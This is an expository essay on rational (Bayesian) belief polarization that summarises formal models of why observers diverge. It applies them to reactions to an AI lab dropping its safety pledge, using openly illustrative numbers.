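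The simplest network has one arrow, from a hypothesis H to the evidence D. Jern, Chang and Kemp, in *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, the 2009 forerunner of this work, showed that persons 1 and 2 move in opposite directions exactly when

$$[P_1(D\mid H)-P_1(D\mid \text{not }H)]\times[P_2(D\mid H)-P_2(D\mid \text{not }H)]<0$$

If both reasoners agree on how probable D is under each hypothesis, the two brackets are equal, so their product is a square and cannot be negative. Different priors alone therefore cannot produce divergence.

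Background beliefs come in with a third node, V. In Family 1, every route from a root node to the evidence passes through H. V might be a company's track record, if all it does is set how much someone trusts the company beforehand. Two people can disagree about the track record as much as they like and will still agree on which way new evidence points. In Family 2, some route to the evidence bypasses H, as when V is the colour Smith is playing. People with different beliefs about V can then diverge. With one added node, Family 2 has three members:

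| How V connects to the evidence | Example of V | Divergence when most probabilities are near 0 or 1 | Divergence when all probabilities are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| V and H each affect the evidence | Which colour Smith is playing, when the question is who plays better | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| V affects both H and the evidence, and H also affects the evidence | A religious or secular worldview, when believers have had their faith challenged | 6.4% | 8.0% |
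| V affects both H and the evidence, and H has no effect of its own | Which of four candidates will win, when the question is which party will | 11.7% | 10.0% |

Jern and colleagues calculated each percentage by generating 20,000 random problems and counting how often two simulated people diverged. In each problem, the two people shared the same conditional probabilities but had different priors. The simulations were meant to check that divergence does not depend on carefully picked numbers, and a range of 4.8% to 11.7% is enough to establish that. The range does not estimate how often real disagreements are reasonable, because nobody knows how closely real problems resemble random ones.

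The 2009 paper includes a proof that convergence, where the two people move towards each other, is exactly as common as divergence. Even in the most favourable set-up, the simulated pair moved in opposite directions in less than a quarter of the trials. Someone who attributes a dispute about a lab to "different background beliefs" could be right, but because moving in opposite directions was the less common outcome in these simulations, they should at least be able to name the belief.

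The equal frequency also undermines the view, which many psychologists have held, that opponents who see mixed evidence can reasonably move towards the middle but not apart. Any network that permits one permits the other. An observer who would praise a supporter and a sceptic for meeting halfway after a safety retreat cannot rule out that they should have moved apart without first looking at their background beliefs.

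### Equivocal and unbalanced evidence

Knowing that a network can produce divergence does not tell us which evidence will do it. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, give the exact condition for the case of one main claim, H, and one background matter, R, each either true or false. There are then four probabilities that the evidence appears:

| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| R true | $p$ | $q$ |
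| R false | $r$ | $t$ |

The evidence is equivocal if $p>q$ while $r<t$, or if both inequalities are reversed. It then supports H for someone sure of R and counts against H for someone sure that R is false, or the other way round. The evidence is unbalanced if both numbers in one row are larger than both numbers in the other, so that it points to one answer about R whatever the truth about H. Benoît and Dubra proved that a piece of evidence can make some pair of people diverge if and only if it is equivocal or unbalanced. (They call this pairwise polarization, and they count pairs who start level.)

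Equivocal evidence works as in the chess game, but unbalanced evidence can count against a claim under either background belief and still raise somebody's confidence in it. In Benoît and Dubra's example, the death penalty either deters murder slightly or has no effect, and states adopt it either because murder is rising there or for unrelated political reasons. A study of two states that adopted it finds that murder rose in both. This result is weak evidence against deterrence whichever reason states have for adopting the penalty, but it is far more probable if they adopt it because murder is rising.

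Suppose two people have already seen a mixed study, in which murder rose in one place and fell in another. It led both to think that *if* states adopt the penalty because murder is rising, deterrence is more likely than not. One gives that explanation of adoption a probability of about 30%, and the other about 3%. The new study makes both consider the explanation more likely. For the first person, this shift is large enough to raise their belief in deterrence, from 50.1% to 50.2%, while the second person's falls from 47.9% to 47.7%. The changes are tiny and go in opposite directions, but both are correct.

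This can only happen to someone whose beliefs about the two matters are already linked. If the beliefs are independent, evidence that is not equivocal moves everyone in the same direction. For example, a person who follows AI companies might have come to trust a lab's leaders because they argued convincingly that rivals would never stop. If the lab and all its rivals then dropped their pledges in the same month, that would be weak evidence against the lab's motives but strong evidence for the leaders' account of the race, so this person could reasonably end up trusting the leaders more.

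Two people can diverge even when they learn only that the answers to two questions are linked. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, showed that they can diverge on every question they are considering at once. Suppose the questions are whether one company is trustworthy and whether voluntary commitments can work at all. An optimist gives "yes" a probability of 5/8 on each question, and a pessimist gives it 3/8. Both then learn that the two answers are the same, but not whether they are yes or no. With the joint beliefs in Danenberg's example, the optimist's probability rises to 3/4 on each question and the pessimist's falls to 1/4.

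Danenberg also proved that two Bayesians who diverge on each question cannot diverge on every combination of the questions. In this example, the optimist's probability that *both* answers are no also rises, from 1/8 to 1/4, because the mixed outcomes have been ruled out. An optimist who learned only this would be wrong to worry less about a double failure.

All this treats a claim as either true or false, whereas good faith is a matter of degree. In *Polarization and Ambiguity*, Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff (2011) proved that if two Bayesians agree on how probable the evidence is at each point on a scale, the evidence cannot shift one person's beliefs as a whole up the scale and the other's down. But Benoît and Dubra found that people can still appear to diverge if they have to answer yes or no. In their example, nuclear power has four possible levels of safety, and two people both count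 the top two as "safe". One thinks level 2 most likely and gives "safe" a probability of 3/8. The other thinks level 3 most likely and gives it 5/8. Evidence that rules out levels 1 and 4 moves these probabilities to 1/3 and 2/3. In the same way, evidence that a company is neither saintly nor cynical could drive apart two people who are only asked whether they trust it.

### A worked example: the lab drops its pledge

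The numbers below are made up for illustration. H is the claim that a lab puts safety ahead of speed when they conflict. R is the claim that one lab's restraint does not lower overall risk, which is roughly what Kaplan meant when he said that stopping wouldn't help anyone. D is the event that the lab drops its pledge to pause.

| If these hold | Probability of D | Why |
|---|---|---|
| H and R | 0.7 | The pledge could force the lab to stop without making anyone safer, so a lab that puts safety first has good reason to drop it. It might still keep its word, since breaking it costs trust. |
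| R but not H | 0.4 | A lab that puts speed first would like to be free of the pledge. But the pledge impresses recruits and regulators, and few people will press the lab to honour it if stopping achieves nothing. |
| H but not R | 0.1 | Restraint works, so a lab that puts safety first would drop the pledge only by mistake or under heavy pressure. |
| Neither | 0.6 | Restraint works, so outsiders will press the lab to honour its pledge. A lab that puts speed first has more reason to get rid of it before they do. |

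D can therefore be evidence for or against a lab putting safety first, depending on whether R is true. D is more probable from a lab that puts safety first than from one that doesn't if R is true (0.7 against 0.4), but much less probable if R is false (0.1 against 0.6).

Observers A and B accept all four numbers, and each treats H and R as independent. A gives H a probability of 0.6 and R a probability of 0.9. B gives H 0.4 and R 0.1. Neither knows whether R is true, so each has to average over both possibilities, weighting them by their own belief in R:

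| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of D if H is true | 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64 | 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16 |
| Probability of D if H is false | 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.58 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.64 / 0.42 = 1.52 | 0.16 / 0.58 = 0.28 |
| Odds on H before | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.50 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 |
| Odds on H after | 2.29 | 0.18 |
| Probability of H after | 0.70 | 0.16 |

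A's trust in the lab rises from 0.60 to 0.70, and B's falls from 0.40 to 0.16. They started on opposite sides of 0.5 and moved further apart, so they have polarized, though neither has made an error.

The retreat changes nothing for a person whose two averages are equal. Writing $x$ for that person's probability of R,

$$0.7x+0.1(1-x)=0.4x+0.6(1-x)$$

which simplifies to $0.8x=0.5$, so $x=0.625$. Anyone who gives R more than 0.625 should trust the lab more after the retreat, and anyone who gives it less should trust the lab less. Benoît and Dubra proved that equivocal evidence always has a tipping point of this kind.

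A person's prior for H does not appear in the equation. If A and B had both started at 0.5 on H and kept their beliefs about R, they would have ended at 0.60 and 0.22. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) describe a similar case in *Diverging Opinions*, using a game of matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two onlookers have different private tips about the first player's coin. These tips alone don't indicate who will win, so the onlookers don't disagree about the winner. Then both receive the same public hint about the other player's coin, and they favour different winners. A disagreement that starts on the day of an announcement may therefore come from beliefs on which the two people had differed for years without noticing.

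A and B should also both become more confident in R. For A, the retreat has a probability of 0.58 if R is true and 0.30 if it is false, so A's confidence in R rises from 0.90 to 0.95. For B, the probabilities are 0.52 and 0.40, so B's confidence rises from 0.10 to 0.13. Both take the retreat as a sign that one lab's restraint does little good, but their opinions of the lab still diverge. Andreoni and Mylovanov give the political example of a country debating whether to help rebels against a foreign dictator. As news about the rebels comes in, everybody may come to agree on what they are like. People who already thought the dictator was worse than the rebels will then support intervention more firmly, and people who thought he was better will oppose it more firmly.

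Of the four likelihoods, the two for a lab that puts speed first, 0.4 in one case and 0.6 in the other, have the weakest reasons for differing, but the result holds without that difference. If both are 0.5, A still rises, to 0.66, and B still falls, to 0.18, with a tipping point of 0.67. The result does depend on 0.7 being higher than 0.4. Someone might lower the 0.7 to 0.3, thinking that a lab that really puts safety first would keep its word even when doing so was futile. The retreat would then count against the lab at every value of R, and A would have no grounds for trusting it more.

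### What the example does not prove

Unlike A, none of the February observers quoted earlier reported more trust in Anthropic's motives, though several accepted something close to R. Perhaps they would have put the 0.7 lower or, like Habryka, were judging a different claim. The November comments are a better candidate for this kind of divergence, though the background belief there would be about the training schedule.

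Jern and colleagues explain how people could have been reasoning rationally in several experiments where opposed groups moved apart, including the death penalty study by Lord and colleagues. They describe their accounts only as plausible explanations that the data cannot rule out. They offer two for the death penalty study. In one, readers suspect that most experts disagree with them and that researchers tend to find what they expect. In the other, readers think of deterrence as having four possible strengths and treat the less likely result as noise. Both accounts reproduce most of the pattern, but nobody asked the participants whether they held either set of beliefs. Jern and colleagues' own experiment, which controlled what people believed beforehand, gave the general approach only qualified support.

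The fact that two such different stories fit one result is a reason for caution. A sympathetic analyst who can choose the background belief and four numbers can justify almost any reaction after the fact. To explain how Christians and sceptics in one study reacted to a story that undermined Christianity, Jern and colleagues had to assume that, on a secular worldview, Christians' faith would have only a 1% chance of being challenged often if Jesus were the son of God. With a less extreme figure, the evidence might not have been equivocal. The same objection applies to the 0.1 and 0.7 in the lab example.

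The reasoner may choose the numbers this way too. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) models people who have several competing accounts of what a piece of evidence means. They give an account extra weight exactly when it leads, given that evidence, to a conclusion they like better. A lab supporter who settled on R = 0.9 only after hearing about the retreat, because R made the retreat look good, would write down the same table as A, and an outsider who saw only the table could not tell them apart.

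If dropping the pledge raises A's trust, keeping it would have to lower A's trust. On the figures above, A's trust would have fallen from 0.60 to 0.48 if the lab had kept its pledge, while B's would have risen from 0.40 to 0.57. A supporter who uses A's reasoning to defend the retreat, but would also have praised the lab for standing firm, is not reasoning like A. Jern and colleagues call this pattern "inevitable belief reinforcement". Their example is a gambler who becomes surer that a roulette wheel favours red whether the ball lands on red, black or green. No set of background beliefs can make that rational. A sceptic who would have dismissed a kept pledge as public relations, and so trusted the lab less either way, has the same problem.

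The example also goes wrong if the lab retreats repeatedly. Suppose each further retreat has the same four probabilities, whatever happened before. B's probability that the lab puts safety first falls to 0.10 after the second retreat, starts to rise with the third, and is above 0.5 by the seventeenth. A retreat is most probable when H and R are both true, so a long enough run of retreats favours that combination over the others. No real sceptic would accept that rise. B would presumably reply that a lab which puts safety first would learn to stop making pledges it cannot keep. That reply is sensible, but it requires changing the table. Four numbers that look reasonable for one event may not suit the next, and a person who has to apply the same numbers to several events has much less room to invent them.

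Benoît and Dubra conclude from their theorem that people who disagree in this way would often do better to discuss the background matter than to gather more evidence on the main one. *Change My View?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model by the philosopher David Freeborn, in which people have many background beliefs at once and further shared evidence can entrench their disagreement. In the worked example, if B came to accept A's 0.9 for R before the retreat, the retreat would raise B's trust from 0.40 to 0.50. If A instead accepted B's 0.1, the retreat would lower A's trust from 0.60 to 0.29. But R is much harder to check than the colour of Smith's pieces, because it concerns what rivals would do if one lab held back, and labs have seldom held back long enough for anyone to find out.

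## When whole camps diverge: earlier evidence and trust in sources

Observers A and B moved apart because they disagreed about R, the claim that one lab's restraint does not lower overall risk. That disagreement does not by itself explain why whole camps diverge. Some supporters of the lab presumably think restraint works and would lose trust after a retreat, while some sceptics think restraint is futile and would gain trust. If such people were as common as people like A and B, the convergence between them would offset the divergence between the others.

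Benoît and Dubra construct a case where exactly this happens. Everyone starts undecided and receives two private hints, one about the main claim and one about the background matter. Each hint is right two times in three. Then everyone sees the same equivocal evidence:

| Hint about the claim | Hint about the background matter | Belief in the claim before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | High | 0.67 | 0.71 |
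| True | Low | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| False | High | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| False | Low | 0.33 | 0.29 |

A believer in the top row and a doubter in the bottom row diverge. But if the right answer to the background question is "high", two-thirds of each group revise upwards, so knowing someone's opinion does not help predict their reaction.

For a population to polarize, people who are more confident in a claim must be more likely to gain confidence when the evidence arrives, so something must link their opinion of the claim to their background belief. Many psychologists think bias creates this link, because people settle on whichever background belief protects their opinion. Benoît and Dubra think evidence that people saw earlier can create it.

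### How earlier evidence sorts people

In the example of the lab that drops its pledge, a crowd might all start by giving H, the claim that the lab puts safety first, a probability of 0.5, and disagree only about R. With the same four made-up probabilities as before, the first retreat raises the probability of H to 0.60 for someone who gives R 0.9 and lowers it to 0.22 for someone who gives R 0.1. The retreat has split the crowd into camps, and you can now tell what a person thinks about restraint from how much they trust the lab.

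If the lab retreats again in the same way, trust rises among everyone who was above about 0.35 after the first retreat and falls among everyone who was below it. The two people just mentioned move to 0.71 and 0.15. An outsider who arrived between the two retreats would see supporters gain trust and sceptics lose it over the same news, and might suspect both of bias, though everyone in the crowd has followed Bayes' rule throughout.

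Benoît and Dubra prove that among people who have all seen the same earlier evidence, a clean split of this kind occurs if and only if the new evidence is equivocal and similar to the old. Two pieces of evidence are similar if $pt-qr$, calculated from the four probabilities defined earlier, has the same sign for both. A positive sign means that the evidence is more favourable to H if R is true than if R is false. For the retreat, $pt-qr$ is 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.38. Unbalanced evidence can move two people in opposite directions without being equivocal, but it cannot split a population in this way. In the death penalty example, the finding that murder rose in both states moves one pair in opposite directions, but everyone above 51% and everyone below 47% becomes less confident in deterrence.

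Of the theorem's three predictions, the most useful for labs is that a population polarizes over familiar evidence but not over unfamiliar evidence. Benoît and Dubra imagine people who formed their views on nuclear deterrence from reports of near misses, and so disagree over whether safeguards matter more than the faults they catch. These people then read that experiments find humans good at weighing risks, and that brain research finds them unpredictable under extreme threat. Their reactions will depend on which kind of research they find more convincing. Because that has little to do with their views on safeguards, individuals will change their minds about deterrence without either camp shifting as a whole.

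By the end of 2026, people who follow AI companies had seen both OpenAI and Anthropic loosen their safety frameworks, partly citing competition each time. If another company did the same, observers would already be divided by their reactions to the earlier cases. Anthropic's November delay was less familiar, because its meaning depends on the company's original training schedule and not on whether restraint works. People's opinions about that schedule were probably related to their earlier opinions, since someone who distrusts Anthropic will more readily guess that the delay was convenient. Supporters were therefore probably more likely than critics to give the company credit.

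Experts who share a body of evidence should be especially prone to polarize. Once they have all read the same material, any remaining differences in opinion can only come from their background beliefs, so their opinions follow those beliefs as closely as possible. Economists who study business cycles agree that wages move little in a recession while employment moves a lot. One school concludes that markets work badly, and another that they work well and the supply of labour is flat. Another such recession will reinforce both views. Most of the people who wrote at length about Anthropic's policy had read the same versions of it, so the next version might well divide them more than it divides casual newspaper readers. A wider split among the experts would not show that they were more biased.

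Benoît and Dubra also predict that people with strong opinions polarize more reliably. When people have seen different pieces of evidence, all similar to the new one, those with moderate views can shift without a clear pattern, but those at the two extremes still move in opposite directions. The prediction covers only the direction of these shifts, which may be small, since someone who already gives a claim a probability of 0.97 cannot move up very far.

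Some existing experiments fit these predictions, though Benoît and Dubra warn that nobody designed them to test the theory. The February reactions fit poorly, since a sorted population would have included some people who came to trust Anthropic's motives more. If the retreat was not equivocal for these observers, R might still divide them over whether the new policy was wise, but not over what it revealed about Anthropic.

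### Trust in sources

Nearly everyone has some view about whom to believe, even though few people have a settled view on whether one lab's restraint lowers risk. Henderson and Gebharter's *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* models this trust by treating each source as either reliable or unreliable. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one says "yes" with a fixed probability whether or not the claim is true. Each person starts with some trust in each source, independent of what they think of the claim.

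A single report cannot make two people diverge in this model. A favourable report raises everyone's confidence, by a lot if they trust the source and by a little if they don't. (The model leaves out sources so deceitful that their denials count as confirmation.) Conflicting reports are different. Suppose a company reports that it is handling a risk well and a critic reports that it is not:

| | Belief in the claim before | Trust in the company's report | Trust in the critic's report | Belief after |
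|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.87 |
| Sceptic | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.20 |

These results assume that an unreliable source gives a "yes" 40% of the time. If both people had started at 0.5 with the trust levels in the table, they would have ended at 0.69 and 0.43, so a difference in trust is enough to separate people who began in agreement. If the supporter and the sceptic had placed the same trust in each source, they would have moved in the same direction however much they disagreed beforehand. To move in opposite directions, people need to rank the two sources differently. Someone who trusts both reports highly and someone who trusts both only slightly will still move in the same direction if they agree on which is more trustworthy.

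Nothing in the model makes supporters trust the company more. If the two people in the table swapped initial opinions but kept their levels of trust, they would converge, to 0.43 and 0.70. Henderson and Gebharter accept that the match between opinion and trust can be accidental, and infer that polarization should appear only some of the time. Here too, an explanation of why whole camps diverge needs something that links opinion to trust.

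The obvious explanation is that people come to trust sources that agree with them, and to some extent they should. Suppose the supporter starts at 0.8 and the sceptic at 0.2, both give each source a trust of 0.5, and unreliable sources say "yes" half the time. If the company says "yes" and the critic says "no", the reports cancel out and both people keep their opinions. But the supporter's trust in the company rises to 0.53 and their trust in the critic falls to 0.13, while the sceptic's figures are reversed, which looks like the start of two camps.

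But if the same two sources repeat their disagreement, the second pair of reports should also cancel out. The supporter's new trust in the company came from the opinion that the company was right, so it cannot independently support that opinion. If the supporter and the sceptic each treated their new trust levels as fresh information, the supporter's confidence that the company was right would rise to 0.91 and the sceptic's would fall to 0.09. In this model, trust can legitimately polarize people only if it rests on something other than the question in dispute, such as how often a source has been right about other matters.

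People also choose how closely to read. *Belief patterns with information processing* (Vaccari, 2024) gives an example in which two people assign probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 to a claim, then see the same report. Its summary is weakly favourable to the claim, but its details, which take effort to read, are strongly unfavourable. The first person rises to 0.78 after the summary and stops, because the details are unlikely to change their decision enough to justify the effort. The second rises to 0.39, finds it worthwhile to read on, and ends at 0.14. Both use their time sensibly and follow Bayes' rule. Had the first person also read the details, they would have dropped to 0.47.

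### Discounting people who disagree

O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, model a community of researchers who share all their data and can still split. Each researcher chooses between an established method that works half the time and a new one that is slightly better. Those who think the new method is better test it and report their results to everyone. If they all take every result at face value, the community always reaches a consensus, usually the correct one.

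O'Connor and Weatherall then have the researchers doubt results from people who disagree with them. A researcher who hears of a result $E$ updates by a rule for uncertain evidence, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey:

$$P_{\text{new}}(H)=P(H\mid E)\,c+P(H\mid \text{not }E)\,(1-c)$$

Here $c$ is the researcher's confidence that the result really occurred. In one version of the model it is

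$$c=1-\min(1,\,m\,d)\,(1-P(E))$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two researchers' beliefs and $m$ sets how quickly trust falls with distance. Between people who agree completely, $c$ is 1. Once $m\,d$ reaches 1, $c$ is no higher than the probability the listener gave the result before hearing of it, so the report changes nothing. With $m=2$, people whose beliefs are 0.5 apart ignore each other.

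In one of O'Connor and Weatherall's examples, a researcher at 0.6 gets a good result with the new method and rises to 0.88. A colleague at 0.3 hears of it and rises only to 0.45. Both moved in the right direction, but the gap between them grew from 0.30 to 0.43, so the colleague will discount the next result more heavily. Across all the settings they tried, half the simulations ended in a lasting split, 40% in a correct consensus and 10% in a false one. They caution against taking these shares seriously, because the shares depend on the settings. With $m=1$, nobody ever ignores anyone completely and a consensus always forms eventually, but it takes two or three times as long.

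O'Connor and Weatherall call the discounting justifiable but do not claim it is rational for the individual. There is a good case for some discounting, because a scientist has to judge whose data to trust, cannot observe reliability directly, and may reasonably take a colleague's wrong conclusions as a sign of poor methods. Some sources do mislead, as the tobacco industry's research committee did. O'Connor and Weatherall also point out that, at any given step, some beliefs about a colleague's honesty would make the formula agree with Bayes' rule.

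But the researchers in the model never revise those beliefs. A rational listener would notice that a distrusted colleague's results kept matching everyone else's, and would begin to trust them again. The model's researchers base trust only on how far apart their opinions are, so they discount evidence that might have ended their disagreement. Since everyone in the model reports honestly, this wastes good data, and the stronger the discounting, the more researchers end up with the false belief. It is reasonable to discount a stranger's evidence this way at first, but irrational to keep doing so when one can check their record. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest judging sources by whether their results persistently differ from most others', or asking a neutral party to review the evidence.

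The first suggestion is hard to apply to AI companies, because a company is often the only source of data about its own models. A sceptic who discounts Anthropic's Risk Reports has no other measurements to compare them with. Outside reviews would help only if the reviewers' views were close enough to the sceptic's to earn some trust.

### Beliefs that line up across issues

Camps usually disagree about several things at once. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) extend the model to two unrelated questions and let trust depend on how far apart two people are on both. In one version, the community has split in half over the first question before anyone considers the second. When opinions on the second question also split, they tend to follow the old division, and more closely than they would if people judged each question separately. The old division could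 also be a social identity such as party membership. On this account, someone's view of a new safety framework might match their view of an older dispute simply because they get both from people they trust.

Freeborn (2024), in *Rational factionalization for agents with probabilistically related beliefs*, obtains a similar pattern without any distrust between people. As in the networks of Jern and colleagues, people see the same evidence and differ only in their starting beliefs. Suppose a barometer indicates low pressure. People who think it works conclude that the pressure is low, while people who think it systematically gives the wrong reading conclude that the pressure is not low, and both groups become surer of their view of the barometer. A population that began with every mixture of views gathers into two clusters. When Freeborn adds a dispute about the type of barometer, four clusters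 form.

Freeborn concludes that rational people who share evidence should expect their beliefs either to converge or to form such clusters, rather than scatter in all directions. This is because they have all learned the same thing about which answers go together. Their overall pictures of the world become more alike in that respect, even while their answers to each separate question move apart. The result describes what they should expect on average, so a surprising piece of evidence can still scatter their beliefs.

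The retreat in the worked example has this effect. It is most probable when H and R are both true and nearly as probable when both are false. For someone undecided about both, the probability that the claims are either both true or both false rises from 0.50 to 0.72. Observers will therefore tend to conclude either that the lab is sincere and restraint is futile, or that the lab is insincere and restraint works. The view that the lab is sincere but should have held back becomes harder to maintain, although nothing has refuted it directly.

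Danenberg works out how far such divergence can go for Bayesians. With two yes-or-no questions, the results in the 2026 revision of that paper are as follows:

| What has to move apart | After one piece of evidence | After endless evidence of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of "yes" on each question | Possible | Possible |
| Also the probability that both answers are yes | Possible | Impossible |
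| Also the probability that at least one answer is yes | Impossible | Impossible |

The middle row changes because endless evidence eventually rules out some combinations of answers but doesn't distinguish among the rest. Everyone's probability for "both yes" rises if that combination survives and falls to zero if it is ruled out.

Evidence can keep one person more confident than another on both questions for good only if it shows that the two answers are the same without indicating which answer is right. If it showed that the answers were opposite, each person's two probabilities would have to add up to 1, so nobody could be more confident than someone else on both. Danenberg compares the polarizing kind of evidence to balanced news coverage, which keeps both extremes plausible without settling which is correct.

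Surveys usually ask about one issue at a time, so the divergence they can detect is the kind that can always arise between people who follow Bayes' rule. If two camps had also moved apart on whether at least one of the claims is true, that would be much harder to explain unless someone had departed from Bayes' rule or the camps had seen different evidence.

### Whether disagreement lasts

Two Bayesians who keep seeing the same evidence will normally end up agreeing if they agree on how probable each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis and the evidence can distinguish the hypotheses. They may look polarized for a long time before then. Benoît and Dubra show that a population can be converging on the truth while each new piece of equivocal evidence moves its most extreme members in opposite directions. In the lab example, the level of trust that separates people who gain trust from people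 who lose it drops from about 0.35 at the second retreat to about 0.13 at the third. Fewer people lose trust each time, but they are still the least trusting. A survey taken around any single event could show polarization without showing much about whether it will last.

People can fail to agree because their evidence is incomplete. If a sincere company and a cynical one would publish the same documents, reading more of them won't show which kind of company published them. Freeborn expects beliefs to merge if people receive enough evidence to settle all the questions that divide them, but warns that more evidence on only one of those questions could deepen the division.

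It can also fail because people are unsure what the evidence means. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even a vanishingly small doubt about how signals relate to the truth can leave a substantial, permanent disagreement. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a two-person example of this. The same reasoning applies to a company's promises.

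Suppose Ann is almost certain that trustworthy companies keep 90% of their safety promises and untrustworthy ones keep 10%. Ben is almost certain that the figures are 70% and 30%. Each allows a tiny probability that their figures are wrong, in which case any rate would be equally likely from either kind of company. They watch one company for a very long time, and it keeps 70% of its promises. Ben expected this rate from a trustworthy company, so he becomes sure that it is one. Ann expected 90% or 10%. As the record grows, 70% becomes so improbable under either figure that she concludes her figures were wrong. The record then gives her no evidence about which kind of company it is, so she returns to what she believed at the start.

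Without that doubt, Ann would have agreed with Ben, because 70% is much closer to 90% than to 10%. The record would also have persuaded her if she had doubted the exact figure but still thought that trustworthy companies keep more than half their promises. A little uncertainty does not always lead to a large disagreement, and Acemoglu and colleagues work out the conditions under which it does.

People who follow AI companies have substantial doubt about what a trustworthy company's record would look like. Karnofsky and his critics disagreed about how far a sincere company would revise its policy, and another revision would not show which side was right.

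## Where standard rational updating ends and biased reasoning begins

Careful reasoners can disagree about a lab's decision because they have different background beliefs, have seen different earlier evidence or trust sources differently. One rule limits which reactions these differences can excuse, though they might seem to excuse almost any.

### The martingale property

The rule is the martingale property: a standard rational reasoner cannot expect future evidence to move a belief in a known direction on average. For a claim $H$ and an event $D$ that will either happen or not, Bayes' rule guarantees that

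$$P(H)=P(D)\,P(H\mid D)+P(\text{not }D)\,P(H\mid \text{not }D)$$

The right-hand side is the average of the two beliefs the person might end up with, weighted by how probable they think each outcome is. If both beliefs were higher than $P(H)$, their average would be too, so the person should already have raised $P(H)$ before the event.

Weighting the earlier figures for observers A and B by how probable each thought the retreat was shows that both obey the rule:

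| | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the lab beforehand | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Probability that the lab drops its pledge | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Trust if it drops the pledge | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Trust if it keeps the pledge | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Weighted average of the two | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Anyone who would take either decision as confirming the same view of the lab, like the gambler at the roulette wheel, breaks it.

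The rule also limits how far each outcome can change someone's trust. Suppose a sceptic is 95% sure that a company will drop its pledge, and would trust the company one percentage point less if it did. The sceptic must then trust the company 19 points more if it keeps the pledge.

But the rule covers only what people expect of their own beliefs. A thinks a retreat is more probable than B does, and so expects B's trust to fall on average, from 0.40 to 0.34. B expects A's to fall from 0.60 to 0.57, and neither is making a mistake. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, makes the same distinction about the models of Jern and colleagues and of Henderson and Gebharter. In those models, someone who knows more than the two people can predict that they will diverge, but they cannot predict it themselves. A long-lasting split doesn't prove that anyone broke the rule either. According to *Persistent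 Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, ideally rational agents can move further apart even if they share an endless and growing stream of evidence.

### Misread and misremembered evidence

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. The economists Matthew Rabin and Joel Schrag modelled biased interpretation in 1999. The person in their model receives a series of signals about a claim and updates by Bayes' rule. But when a signal goes against the person's current view, there is a probability $q$ that they misread it as support without realizing it.

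Suppose the signals are 70% accurate, $q$ is 0.5, and the person wrongly believes the claim. Only 30% of the signals support it, but the person misreads half of the other 70% as support, and so sees support 65% of the time. Someone who was right and read every signal correctly would see support 70% of the time. These rates are so close that the person's memory of the signals gives little hint of a problem.

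The misreading produces the drift that the martingale property rules out. If someone is 70% confident in the claim, a supporting signal raises their confidence to 84% and an opposing one lowers it to 50%. If they read signals correctly, 58% would look supportive and their average confidence would stay at 70%. With the misreading, 79% look supportive and average confidence rises to 77%. The person also becomes overconfident. If 70% was the right starting confidence, the claim is true only 75% of the time when they reach 84%.

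More evidence does not always cure this. A false belief tends to grow stronger once the person sees support for it more than half the time. If the signals have accuracy $p$, that happens when

$$(1-p)+q\,p>\tfrac12,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{p-\frac12}{p}$$

For signals that are 70% accurate, the threshold for $q$ is about 0.29. The person eventually learns the truth if $q$ is below that, but may become ever surer of something false if it is higher, though this is not very likely just above the threshold. Someone whose remembered signals favour a false claim by three is 93% confident in it. At $q=0.3$, they still have about an 89% chance of becoming undecided again at some point, compared with about 16% at $q=0.5$.

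Rabin and Schrag did not explain why people misread signals. Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, trace the error to memory. In their model, some signals are clear and others are ambiguous. An ambiguous signal can be read either way and is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so it should leave beliefs unchanged. But people in the model interpret each ambiguous signal to fit their current view, remember only the interpretation, and later count it as if the signal had been clear.

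In their example, ten signals arrive: three clear ones for the claim, two clear ones against it, and five ambiguous ones. Each clear signal doubles or halves the odds. Two people who started at 0.75 and 0.25, and who remembered which signals were ambiguous, would end at 0.86 and 0.40, so both would become more confident in the claim. In the model, each person instead remembers the ambiguous signals as support for their initial view. The first remembers eight signals for and two against, and ends above 0.99. The second remembers three for and seven against, and ends at 0.02.

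The threshold for a permanent error has the same formula as before, with the share of ambiguous signals in place of $q$. In this example, it is one in four.

The order of the evidence also matters. Fryer and colleagues rearrange the same ten signals so that the two clear ones against the claim come first. A person who began slightly in favour of the claim now turns against it, interprets all five ambiguous signals as evidence against it, and ends up rejecting it. Someone who updated on the full record would reach the same belief in either order. If people remember the actions of AI companies in this way, whether they first heard of Anthropic keeping a promise or breaking one could determine how they interpret every ambiguous decision after it.

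Interpreting unclear evidence to fit one's current beliefs makes some sense. A parent deciding whether to step in has to interpret an unclear situation, and the best guess is the one that fits what they already believe. The mistake comes later, when they count that guess as evidence. Fryer and colleagues proved that always going with one's current view is close to the best policy for someone who cares mainly about getting the next few decisions right. A more patient person should interpret ambiguous signals by coin toss for a while, so that they roughly cancel out, and only later start trusting their own view.

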